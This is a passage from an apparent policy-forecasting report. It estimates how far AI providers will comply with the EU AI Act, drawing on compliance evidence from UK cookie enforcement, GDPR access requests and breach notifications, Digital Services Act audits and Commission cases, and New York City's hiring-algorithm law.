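compliance = unprompted rate + (1 − unprompted rate) × share of offenders contacted × correction rate

The ICO contacted every offender it found, so the formula gives 0.415 + 0.585 × 1 × 0.964 = 0.979, which matches the ICO's result. If it had contacted only a fifth of them with the same success rate, compliance would have been 53%. If it had contacted all of them with noyb's success rate of 42% instead of its own 96%, compliance would have been 66%.

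The number of firms a regulator can reach therefore matters as much as how those firms respond. The AI Office's first round of information requests suggests it can contact every large provider, as the ICO did with large websites. But a request for information is a weaker prompt to comply, because it does not tell the company what to fix.

### Testing the 96%

The ICO's three checks cover only a small part of the law, so the UK result does not prove that nearly every firm obeys once a regulator writes to it. The checks concern advertising cookies, and a website could pass them with a vague description of what it does with the data. The faults were also specific and easy to fix. Craig Murphy, who runs the marketing agency ALT Agency, describes the typical fix as a configuration change that takes a few hours. An AI provider that has not evaluated its model properly has months of work ahead,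 and a regulator's letter cannot shorten that work much.

Suppliers also helped. The ICO pressed the consent-management platforms to change their products, and by early 2026 OneTrust and Usercentrics had built UK templates in line with its guidance. Dimova and colleagues found that the platforms had responded little to regulators up to 2024, so this was a change. Some websites may have complied by accepting their supplier's new template. AI providers have the Code of Practice and the AI Office's template, but nobody can supply them with a finished summary of their own training data.

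The 1,000 websites were the largest in the country, and smaller ones might respond to a letter less often, or never open it. But the largest of these websites were not more compliant to begin with. If the 134 that the ICO had contacted by January were all the failures among the top 200, then 67% of the top 200 initially failed, compared with 56% of the other 800. The websites checked later may also have had more warning, since the campaign was already public. The 41.5% could include some that complied because they expected a letter, which would make the unprompted rate lower.

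Some of the 564 would also have improved without a letter. In the archived pages, the share of banners with a reject option was still rising in 2024 on websites that no regulator had contacted individually. A year of that trend might account for a modest part of the corrections, but not for anything close to 96%.

The ICO chose the tests, ran them and announced the results, and its wording has grown stronger. The ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (April 2026) reports that 992 websites met its three checks "at the time of their most recent test", which was on various past dates. An ICO executive, quoted in WiredGov's *Final storage and access technologies guidance published*, said that 99% of the top 1,000 "now meet compliance standards for cookie banners", which sounds like a claim that they comply with the law today.

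Those dates matter because a website that passes can later stop complying. If the ICO retests failing websites until they pass but rechecks the others less often, its total will rise even while some earlier passes lapse. The ICO has warned that websites might go back to their old practices if they think nobody is looking, and says it will test periodically. It has not published a rate for a single date, which would require retesting all 1,000 websites at about the same time.

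Outsiders cannot easily retest the websites the ICO tested, because the ICO (2026) refused a request in March for the list. The closest thing to an independent retest is ALT Agency's test of 200 household-name websites in 20 sectors. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* reports that 120 of them set analytics or marketing cookies before the visitor touched the banner. The agency ran the test in February 2026, according to the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce's *Majority of UK websites failing cookie compliance checks* (2026), so it took place between the ICO's counts of 979 and 992.

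Both results could be right, because ALT Agency counted analytics cookies and the ICO's checks did not. UK law now allows some cookies for aggregate statistics without prior consent if the website explains them and offers a simple way to object. The exception does not cover tracking individual users or measuring advertising, as Mondaq explains. Some of the 120 websites may therefore have complied with the law.

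The other possibility is that some websites relapsed. Suppose all 200 websites were on the ICO's list and all 21 of its December failures were among the 120. The remaining 99 would have passed the ICO's checks at some earlier date. Each of them either set only analytics cookies, had gone back to setting advertising cookies early, or was misjudged by one of the testers. The published totals do not show how many belong in each group, so a forecaster who uses the 96% should treat it as the share of large firms that fix a clearly described fault at least once when the fix is cheap.

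## Data-protection duties that outsiders see less easily

Anyone can check a website's cookie banner, but most of what the GDPR requires happens inside the company. People can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them, and only the person who asked sees the reply. A company that loses customer data must report the breach to the data protection authority, but if it doesn't, outsiders may never find out. Most of the AI Act's duties are similarly hard for outsiders to see, so these GDPR duties should be a closer guide than cookie banners, though measurements of compliance with them are much patchier.

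### Asking companies for personal data

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask a company whether it holds data about them and get a copy, normally within a month. Researchers test this by opening accounts, using the service for a while and then sending a request.

Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat*, requested their personal data from 341 organisations, nearly all of them among the top websites in their category. They could not get it from 36% of the organisations. Of those that dealt with the request, 88.6% met the GDPR's deadline. Van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026), in *Let My Data Go*, compare eleven earlier studies and put the 2020 study's response rate at 71%. Combined with the 88.6%, that means about 63% of all the organisations replied in time.

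Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?*, sent requests for personal data in the names of invented users to the vendors of 225 apps popular in Germany. In each of the three rounds, in 2015, 2018 and 2019, 19% to 26% of the vendors were unreachable or did not reply. The researchers counted an answer as acceptable if the vendor sent the data or credibly explained that it no longer had any. The acceptable share fell from 53% in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, to 41% in 2019, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020). The researchers had expected the law to improve responses. Part of the fall may be due to their ageing test accounts, 27% of which disappeared during the study.

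Neither study checked replies against what the companies collected. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) did this in *RADS-Checker* for apps in a large European app market. They used GPT-4 to read 600 privacy policies and found that 54.5% promised users a copy of their data. They then sent requests to 200 top-ranked apps, and 34 (17%) supplied a copy. Finally, they recorded ten kinds of data that those 34 apps read from a phone, such as its location and IP address, and looked for them in the copies, only one of which was complete.

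The test behind that last result is stricter than it looks. All 34 apps read the network type (whether the phone was on Wi-Fi or mobile data), but only one copy included it, and this omission alone was enough to fail the other 33. An app can read the network type without the company storing it, in which case there may be nothing to hand over. The copies more often included data that users are more likely to care about, with the IP address in 13 of 27 and the location in six of 14.

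The most recent figures come from noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), which covers 121 access requests connected with the campaign group's own cases since 2018.

| Study | Sample | Replied | Replied in time | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bufalieri and colleagues | 341 organisations | 71% | 63% | 64% supplied data |
| Kröger and colleagues | 225 apps, three rounds | 74–81% | – | 41% acceptable in 2019 |
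| Li and colleagues | 200 apps | 47% of those emailed | – | 17% supplied a copy, one of 34 copies complete |
| noyb | 121 requests | About 70% | – | 16.5% satisfactory |

(A dash marks a missing figure.)

Apart from the emailed apps, the studies found fairly similar shares of companies that did not reply, between a fifth and just under a third. Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel's *Needle in the Haystack* (2023) similarly got no answer from six of 27 websites and apps. Response rates vary more across the other European studies that Van Kempen and colleagues list, from 55% to 93%, with the highest rate among popular websites.

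The studies agree much less about quality, partly because each team set its own standard. noyb's 16.5% is also low because the group takes on companies it suspects of breaking the law, so its sample over-represents companies that do. It did limit the sample to two complaints per company, which stops a few bad companies from dominating the result.

Companies that reply usually do so on time, including in California, where the privacy law gives data brokers, which trade in data about people they have no direct relationship with, 45 days to respond. An earlier study by van Kempen's team, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), found that more than 40% of registered brokers never replied, but 90.7% of those that did were on time. Some companies may fail to reply out of carelessness, which a reminder can fix. A review of research on privacy laws, *SoK: Technical Implementation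 and Human Impact of Internet Privacy Regulations* (2023), cites estimates of non-compliance with access requests from 24% to 46%, and one study in which a reminder email reduced non-compliance to 20%.

### A company that granted nothing

Xandr, an advertising broker owned by Microsoft, granted none of the access or deletion requests it received in 2022, according to noyb's *Microsoft's Xandr grants GDPR rights at a rate of 0%* (2024), which uses statistics that Xandr published. Neowin's *Privacy group NOYB files GDPR complaint against Microsoft's ad broker firm Xandr* gives the totals as 1,294 access requests and 660 deletion requests.

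noyb calls this a 0% response rate, but Xandr did reply to the man whose complaint noyb filed. It told him that it could not identify him, and refused. Fortune (2024) reported the explanation that Xandr gives people, according to the complaint: its platform holds only pseudonymous data. The GDPR does allow a company to refuse if it can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person asking. noyb's answer is that picking out individuals is what Xandr does for a living.

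The Italian data protection authority told noyb in February 2025 that it was investigating. noyb still listed the case as pending some 15 months after the complaint. Whether Xandr's compliance rate was also 0% depends on whether its refusals were lawful. A single company policy could have produced all 1,954 refusals, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,954 separate ones. A forecaster who pooled requests from many companies would therefore give Xandr far too much weight.

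### What insiders report

Access requests test only one duty. The people best placed to judge compliance with the others work on data protection inside companies or advise them. In January 2024 noyb published a survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, *GDPR: a culture of non-compliance?* About 74% said that an authority inspecting an average company would find relevant violations.

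The 74% is the share of respondents who believed that a typical company has relevant violations, not the share of companies that break the GDPR. If every respondent believed that 60% of companies had relevant violations, all of them could have answered yes. One violation is also enough for a yes. If a company has 20 separate duties and a 93% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, the chance that it breaches at least one is 1 − 0.93^20, or 77%. An inspector would therefore find a violation at most such companies, even though compliance with each duty was high.

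The sample is biased because people who answer a campaign group's survey are more likely to share its view that enforcement is too weak, and stricter enforcement would make their own work more important. But the survey asked about an average company, so respondents could be frank without accusing their employer. The 74% figure is decent evidence that full compliance with the GDPR is uncommon, but it is almost no help in estimating the compliance rate for any particular duty.

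Regulators have assessed compliance more favourably. In 2024, national authorities sent companies and public bodies a questionnaire about access requests, and 1,185 responded. About two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average" to "high", according to the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together (EDPB (2025)). These are grades without percentages, and they rest largely on what organisations told their own regulator. Test requests are better evidence for a forecast because somebody outside the company judges the answer.

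In the regulators' exercise, larger organisations and those that receive many requests tended to comply better, according to the announcement reproduced in EFDPO's *CEF 2024*, perhaps because they have automated the work. Among the apps in Li and colleagues' study that promised a copy, 23 of 30 delivered one through the account settings, compared with 18 of 72 by email. But *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) examined replies from seven services, including Amazon, Apple and Google, and found that none met every requirement. Large AI providers may also answer reliably but incompletely.

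### Breach notifications

The GDPR also requires companies to report data breaches, and this duty is the closest parallel to the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. A company that loses personal data, or lets the wrong people see it, must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authority usually depends on the company to report the breach.

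The law firm DLA Piper compiles national totals of reported data breaches every year. Companies in the countries covered by its *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reported an average of 443 breaches a day in the year to 27 January 2026, up 22% on the year before. Rates per head vary greatly between countries.

| Country | Notifications per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 223.8 |
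| Denmark | 167.1 |
| Germany | 41.0 |
| Austria | 18.9 |
| France | 13.7 |
| Belgium | 10.2 |
| Italy | 4.0 |
| Romania | 1.4 |

The Netherlands and Belgium are neighbours with similar economies and the same law, yet the Dutch rate of breach reports is 22 times the Belgian rate. If breaches were equally common in both countries and Dutch companies reported exactly what they should, Belgian companies would be reporting less than 5% of the breaches they should.

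Under-reporting is unlikely to account for the whole gap, because a breach has to pass through several stages before it appears in the statistics:

notifications per head = breaches per head × share noticed × share judged reportable × share of those reported

Modest differences at each stage can multiply into a large gap. Suppose the Netherlands has twice as many breaches per head as Belgium, and Dutch companies notice twice the share of them and judge 2.2 times the share of those reportable. To produce the 22-fold gap, Dutch companies would then need to report only 2.5 times the share of reportable breaches that Belgian companies do (2 × 2 × 2.2 × 2.5 = 22). These factors are invented, but they show that the same gap could arise with a Belgian reporting rate that is 40% of the Dutch rate instead of 5%.

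Differences between countries are likely at each stage. Dutch companies have had a national duty to report breaches since 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, so they may have better reporting routines. They may also report trivial cases, such as a letter sent to the wrong address, to be safe. When hackers break into one software supplier, each of its customers may have to file a separate notification, so a country's total can depend on a few large incidents.

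The notification statistics are unreliable. Bulgaria's count rose from 38 to 382 in a year, probably more because of recording practices or incomplete data than because breaches increased tenfold. DLA Piper warns that some countries have changed how they record notifications. Several countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and Italy, had not yet published full figures for 2025, so the firm extrapolated from part of the period.

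Even with generous allowances, the lowest rates are hard to believe. Romania's rate means about 250 notifications a year in a country of some 18 million people. Many companies there are probably either failing to notice breaches or failing to report them. Only failing to report them violates the notification duty, and the two can't be told apart from the data.

A change in the law could also reduce the number of breach notifications without any change in compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting notifications to breaches that pose a high risk to people and extending the deadline to 96 hours. This proposal is separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026.

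To measure the compliance rate, researchers would need a list of breaches from another source, such as the websites where criminals publish stolen data, and would have to check how many the companies had reported. National totals cover only reported breaches, so a forecaster can use them to argue that reporting is uneven, but not to choose a starting compliance rate, such as 5% or 40%.

### Does compliance fall as duties become harder to see?

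In Li and colleagues' study, more than half of the apps promised in a public document to give users a copy of their data, 17% of those tested supplied one, and hardly any supplied everything. This decline suggests that compliance falls when outsiders can see a duty less easily, but some of it is built into the count, since only an app that supplies a copy can supply a complete one. Gathering one user's data from several databases also takes more work than adding a sentence to a privacy policy. Because visibility and effort change together in the access studies, the fall could be due to either.

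California offers a fairer comparison, because data brokers there have both a public duty and a less visible one. Registered brokers must post yearly figures on the requests they receive, either in their privacy policies or beside them. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked all 522 registered brokers after the July 2025 deadline. Of these, 54% had posted a total number of requests, and only 9% had met all the posting requirements. In van Kempen's earlier study, 57% of the brokers had replied to an access request. The shares of brokers that did at least something are almost the same, although only the posting duty is public.

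The two studies used different tests at different times, so the small difference between 54% and 57% means little. What brokers must post is also public mostly in theory, since few people read to the end of a data broker's privacy policy. Companies may respond to the chance that somebody will look and complain, rather than to whether somebody could look. Many websites also broke the rules on cookie banners in full view, which is a further reason to doubt that visibility improves compliance.

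Like the cookie studies, the access studies show a gap between formal and substantive compliance. A forecaster can therefore use a lower rate for substantive compliance, but cannot justify a further fixed deduction just because a duty is hidden. None of these studies gives a compliance rate for duties such as internal risk assessments and security measures, which most resemble the frontier-risk duties, so the forecast should be a wide range.

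## The Digital Services Act: a few large firms under the Commission

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer than the GDPR to supplying a compliance rate for internal risk work. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each service must annually assess the "systemic risks" it creates, such as the spread of illegal products or harm to children. Under Article 35, it must take measures to reduce them.

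The AI Act's design is much like the DSA's. Both laws bind a small group of large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and both leave the first assessment of risk to the company. The Commission alone enforces the DSA's systemic-risk duties, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains. Its cases move from requests for information to formal proceedings, preliminary findings and a final decision, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers 2026).

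OpenAI joined them on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot under these rules and one of 28 designated services. OpenAI's new duties start around the turn of the year. Because the designation covers the ChatGPT service, while the AI Act's duties concern the models behind it, OpenAI will have to do two separate sets of risk work for the Commission.

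The comparison with the AI Act has limits. The maximum DSA fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA also requires a yearly independent audit and makes platforms publish both the audit report and the risk assessment. Some platform risks are also easy to test from outside. For example, anyone can order a toy from an online marketplace and check whether it is safe.

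### Publishing a report and getting it right

Very large platforms must publish a report every six months on how they moderate content. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analysed the first 19 audit reports, which came out in late 2024. The auditors found that all 19 services had published their moderation reports on schedule, but only 12 (63%) had met the requirements for the reports' basic content.

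Some of the failures were plain errors. Zalando's auditor recalculated figures from internal data and got different numbers from those the company had published. Booking.com misstated how many orders it had received from national authorities about illegal or unsafe products. X left out the grounds for users' complaints and the error rates of its automated systems. LinkedIn's auditor could not reach a conclusion because the company had no documented inventory of the systems that produced its figures.

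The second round, published in late 2025, had the same gap. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Of these, 96% received a fully positive opinion on publishing their reports on schedule, while 43% received one on the reports' basic content and another 30% received a positive opinion with comments. KPMG left out Temu and XNXX, which had not published an audit report by December 2025, so these rates cover only services that had. KPMG also audits some of the platforms.

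These rates are a reasonable starting point for the training-data summary, another public document that large companies must produce under the Commission's supervision. They suggest that nearly all large providers will publish something once the Commission can fine them, and that about a quarter of the documents will fall short. But outsiders will miss some of the errors in these summaries because they can't check them against a company's internal data, as a platform's auditor can.

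### Advertisement archives and data for researchers

The DSA requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show. A platform can nominally meet this duty with an archive that is almost unusable. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that when the Commission fined X in December 2025, it found that X's archive lacked clear information on what the advertisements contained and who had paid for them. The repairs X later promised, listed in the datalawgy newsletter's *DSA tracker #10*, suggest that searches had taken up to 200 seconds and delivered their results in separate Excel files.

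In KPMG's second-round figures, between 66% and 86% of services received a fully positive opinion on their archive, depending on the part of the duty audited. The figure was lowest for the part KPMG describes as accessibility.

Platforms must also give researchers access to public data, and the auditors and the Commission disagree about whether they do. No auditor issued a negative opinion on any researcher-access duty in the second round. Yet the Commission fined X partly for failing to provide this access, and it has issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on the same duty. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had found the company compliant after reviewing its internal processes, although the Commission had already made preliminary charges that X was in breach.

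Some of the positive opinions concerned procedures that nobody had used. The DSA lets approved researchers request non-public data through a separate route, but KPMG notes that platforms received no such requests during the audit period, so auditors could check only that policies and intake forms were in place. An AI provider's procedure for reporting serious incidents could pass the same kind of check without ever having been used.

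### The share of duties that auditors judged met

The first round of audits allows a comparison across all duties. The table uses Zornetta's counts and includes only the duties that applied to each service. "No verdict" means the auditor either lacked evidence or declined to judge a duty that the Commission was investigating.

| Service | Duties | Met | Partly or not met | No verdict | Share met |
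|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Google Shopping | 64 | 62 | 2 | 0 | 97% |
| Snapchat | 67 | 64 | 3 | 0 | 96% |
| YouTube | 65 | 62 | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Apple App Store | 81 | 77 | 4 | 0 | 95% |
| Google Maps | 74 | 70 | 4 | 0 | 95% |
| Google Search | 34 | 32 | 2 | 0 | 94% |
| Pinterest | 65 | 61 | 4 | 0 | 94% |
| Google Play | 64 | 58 | 6 | 0 | 91% |
| X | 83 | 72 | 9 | 2 | 87% |
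| Amazon | 81 | 69 | 12 | 0 | 85% |
| Bing | 32 | 26 | 3 | 3 | 81% |
| TikTok | 70 | 53 | 11 | 6 | 76% |
| Zalando | 87 | 64 | 5 | 18 | 74% |
| Instagram | 68 | 50 | 4 | 14 | 74% |
| Facebook | 66 | 47 | 5 | 14 | 71% |
| LinkedIn | 69 | 46 | 19 | 4 | 67% |
| AliExpress | 78 | 40 | 19 | 19 | 51% |
| Booking.com | 80 | 33 | 17 | 30 | 41% |

Together, the auditors judged 1,063 of 1,305 duties met, or 81%. The share would be 89% if duties without a verdict were left out, and 90% if they had all been met.

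Zornetta's "met" category is generous, since it seems to include duties on which the auditor wanted improvements. KPMG counts 72% of the verdicts in the same round as positive, 17% as positive with comments and 11% as negative, and the first two add up to the same 89% that Zornetta counts as met. In the second round, the shares were 79%, 15% and 6%.

A single service's change between rounds is hard to interpret. Wikipedia went from a perfect score to the highest share of negative opinions, but its second audit contained only one opinion per article of the law. KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article, so a single fault could count several times. X went from nine failed duties to none after replacing its auditor.

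As with the GDPR, full compliance is rare despite good marks on individual duties. Only 6% of the second-round opinions on individual duties were negative, but 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall.

### Why auditors say little about risk

Auditors' opinions were much less positive on the risk duties than on publishing. In the second round, 32% of services received a fully positive opinion on identifying and assessing their risks, and another 45% received a positive opinion with comments. For reducing those risks, the figures were 30% and 43%. Auditors gave only one service a negative opinion on its risk assessment and reached no conclusion on four.

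A positive opinion on these duties mainly means that the platform has documented its process. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed the first-round reports and found that auditors largely checked whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, a platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to make this assessment, but did not say whether a particular launch should have triggered one. The law has no settled benchmark for a good risk assessment, and platforms often defined their own, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

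Platforms also choose and pay their auditors. FTI Consulting was the only first-round auditor to issue negative opinions on the risk duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks covered by those duties. X declined to make the changes FTI recommended, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then hired BDO. BDO withheld opinions on the duties under investigation, as an industry group it belongs to advises auditors to do.

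This practice means that auditors are most likely to give no verdict on the companies that the Commission suspects, so a compliance rate calculated only from the verdicts they do give will tend to be too high.

Later findings have also cast doubt on some of the auditors' favourable opinions. Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive audit in the second round. In March 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat had breached the DSA, criticising its risk assessment and its reliance on visitors to declare their own age. These criticisms concern the central risk of a pornography site, which is access by minors.

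KPMG says that risk frameworks "matured" between the first two rounds. The campaign group Liberties compared the reports themselves and found no meaningful progress in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. Both can be right, because a company can improve its procedures without improving its analysis. A third round of reports came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that makes such comparisons easier.

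Outside scrutiny was even harder at first. The Commission refused a request for a large social media platform's 2023 risk assessment, and the European Ombudsman (2026) found that the refusal was maladministration.

### From opening to outcome

The Commission's own cases are a stricter test, though there are few of them. The table lists the main cases that have reached at least a preliminary finding or a settlement. It counts the months from the opening of formal proceedings to the outcome, or to the latest preliminary finding if the case is pending.

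| Company and subject | Opened | Preliminary finding | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: verification badge, advertisement archive, researchers' access | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 24 |
| Temu: illegal products | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 |
| AliExpress: illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 28 |
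| TikTok: Lite rewards programme | April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Under 4 |
| AliExpress: advertising, recommendations and other issues | March 2024 | None | Binding commitments, 18 June 2025 | 15 |
| TikTok: advertisement archive | February 2024 | May 2025 | Binding commitments, 5 December 2025 | 22 |
| TikTok: addictive design and "rabbit hole" effects | February 2024 | February and November 2026 | Pending | 33 |
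| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | Pending | 31 |
| Meta: under-13s and addictive design | May 2024 | April and July 2026 | Pending | 26 |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos: access by minors | May 2025 | March 2026 | Pending | 10 |

The Commission also opened cases in 2026 against X over its Grok chatbot, and against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com.

On 16 May 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against Meta over children under 13, and it issued its preliminary finding in April 2026. Loyens & Loeff mistakenly give the later date as the opening of the case. A forecaster who used it would underestimate the length of the case by almost two years.

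The three fines took an average of 24 months. That average underestimates how long cases take because it leaves out those still running. The Commission needed 31 months just to reach a preliminary finding against Meta on scam advertisements. Medical researchers correct for the same bias in survival estimates by including the time that surviving patients have lived so far. The size of the Commission's team and pressure from the US government may also affect the pace.

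KPMG counted 58 requests for information under the DSA by January 2026, of which 15 (26%) had led to formal investigations. That share may rise as the Commission works through the newer requests. Even so, 26% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of a formal investigation for a typical company that received an AI Act request in August 2026, because the Commission sent those requests in bulk, while many DSA requests followed signs of a specific problem. KPMG's count of later outcomes is less reliable, since its list of settlements omits AliExpress's commitments of June 2025 and TikTok's of December 2025.

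### What the Commission found wrong with risk assessments

The Commission objected that Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu. According to Loyens & Loeff, the assessment underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products and did not properly examine how the design of the service helped those products spread. The Commission supported its case with a mystery-shopping exercise, in which a high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests and many of the baby toys were dangerous.

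The Commission looked more closely at how AliExpress measured its own performance. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had not checked whether it had enough staff to review suspect listings, and that it judged its moderation by a single, flattering metric. The company's own tests found that counterfeit clothing and unsafe toys stayed online for weeks after someone flagged them. Sellers could avoid stricter checks by putting a product in the wrong category.

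The findings against Meta concern evidence the company overlooked. The Commission called Meta's assessment concerning children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because the company gave too little weight to outside research on how many young children use Facebook and Instagram (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group). On addictive design, the Commission said Meta had disregarded information about how long minors spend on its services at night.

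The latest finding is the most useful for forecasting because it covers several years. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures promoting investments. It adds that the risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four yearly reports, and that Meta failed to learn from experience.

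Those four reports run from 2023 to 2026, and the Commission opened its case in April 2024. If the Commission's account is right, Meta prepared three of the four reports while under investigation for this problem and still did not fix it. The UK cookie campaign, by contrast, had a 96% correction rate. Meta's problem is much more expensive to fix, since it would have to pay for checking advertisers' identities and may lose some of them as a result. In that respect it is closer to the frontier-risk duties.

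These cases also suggest that the Commission might object to an AI provider's safety report that describes the risks of language models in general or relies on one favourable benchmark, because these faults have already led to fines. But in those cases the Commission had to show that illegal goods were reaching customers, which is easier than showing that a provider has underestimated the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

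### Replies, repairs and court cases

The companies dispute most of this. Temu called its fine disproportionate and said it was considering an appeal. TikTok rejected the finding on addictive design as an "entirely meritless depiction" of its platform. Meta disagreed with the finding on children under 13 but said it would keep working with the Commission.

X, its sister company xAI and Elon Musk have gone to the EU courts to challenge the first fine. X has nevertheless submitted a plan to repair its advertisement archive and its researcher access, and the Commission has accepted the plan. A court challenge is therefore weak evidence that a company will refuse to comply.

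A fine does not bring immediate compliance either. The Commission gave AliExpress three months, until 20 October 2026, to submit an action plan. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide. The company could therefore remain in breach for most of the year in which it paid the fine. If a compliance question resolves soon after a fine, forecasters should not assume that the company has fixed the problem by then.

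Companies have had mixed results in court on other parts of the DSA. Amazon and Zalando both lost challenges to their designation and have appealed, according to Peers. The EU's General Court rejected all of Amazon's arguments that the special rules for very large platforms violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. Amazon had earlier won a temporary order delaying its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but a higher court overturned the order. TikTok and Meta won their cases over the Commission's supervisory fees, and the Commission has appealed.

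Settlements are quicker, but they can leave the main problem unresolved. TikTok withdrew its Lite rewards programme, which paid people to watch videos, within four months. Its later settlement over advertising allowed up to a year for the promised changes. AliExpress settled several issues in June 2025, and on the same day the Commission issued the preliminary finding on illegal products that led to the €550 million fine. A forecaster who counted the settlement as compliance would have been wrong about the most serious duty in the case.

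### How many services have failed the risk duties

The Commission's cases give a rough upper limit on compliance. Of the 28 designated services, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were designated too recently for their risk work to have been judged, which leaves 25. The Commission has fined two of these, Temu and AliExpress, over their risk assessments. It has issued preliminary findings about risk work at six more: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos. Stripchat does not count because the Commission has dropped its designation.

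share with an adverse finding = (2 + 6) / 25 = 32%

If the Commission confirms its preliminary findings, at most 68% of these services have consistently met the risk duties. The true share could be much lower, because the Commission has not cleared the other 17. It has never issued a finding on the risk work of some of them, and its case on X's risk work is unfinished. It also chose its cases because it suspected a problem, so the 32% does not come from a random sample and can't be assumed to hold for the others.

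Auditors would have given little warning. In the second round they issued only one negative opinion on risk assessment, so they flagged at most one of the eight services. They withheld judgement on others, and Temu and XNXX had not published an audit.

A forecaster could start with a range of 30% to 68% for substantive compliance with the frontier-risk duties. The lower figure is the share of services with a fully positive audit on reducing risks, and the upper figure is the share without an adverse finding from the Commission. Even 30% may be too high, given how auditors reach their opinions.

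## Sector rules and earlier rules on algorithms

The Commission designates each very large platform by name, so anyone can look up which services owe the DSA's heaviest duties. Other laws, most clearly New York City's law on hiring algorithms, let companies decide whether a duty applies to them, which can make it impossible to calculate a compliance rate.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that ranks job applicants, unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

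Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for these documents in autumn 2023. The students searched as a careful applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers about anything they had missed. In total, they found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

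Even 5% may be too high an estimate for a typical employer. The researchers drew their 391 employers at random from a list of 511, to which they had added employers identified in a pilot study. The pilot had found audits from 14 employers. If all 14 were on the list, about 11 would have been in the sample (14 × 391 / 511), and they could account for most of the 18 audits.

The larger problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 had to publish anything. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and an applicant can't see how much weight the score carries.

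Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing audit may mean that the employer uses no such tool, uses one in a way the law doesn't cover, is still looking for an auditor, or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them to hire for New York jobs.

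The arithmetic shows how little the count can settle:

compliance rate = share of employers with a published audit / share of employers the law covers

Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 published audits, or 5.2%. Dividing that share by the share of employers the law covers gives the compliance rate. If the law covers 80% of them, compliance is about 7%. If it covers 20%, compliance is 26%, and if it covers only the 14 that published, compliance is 100%. The students' findings are consistent with all three rates. The calculation also assumes that only covered employers publish audits, but one employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was outside the law.

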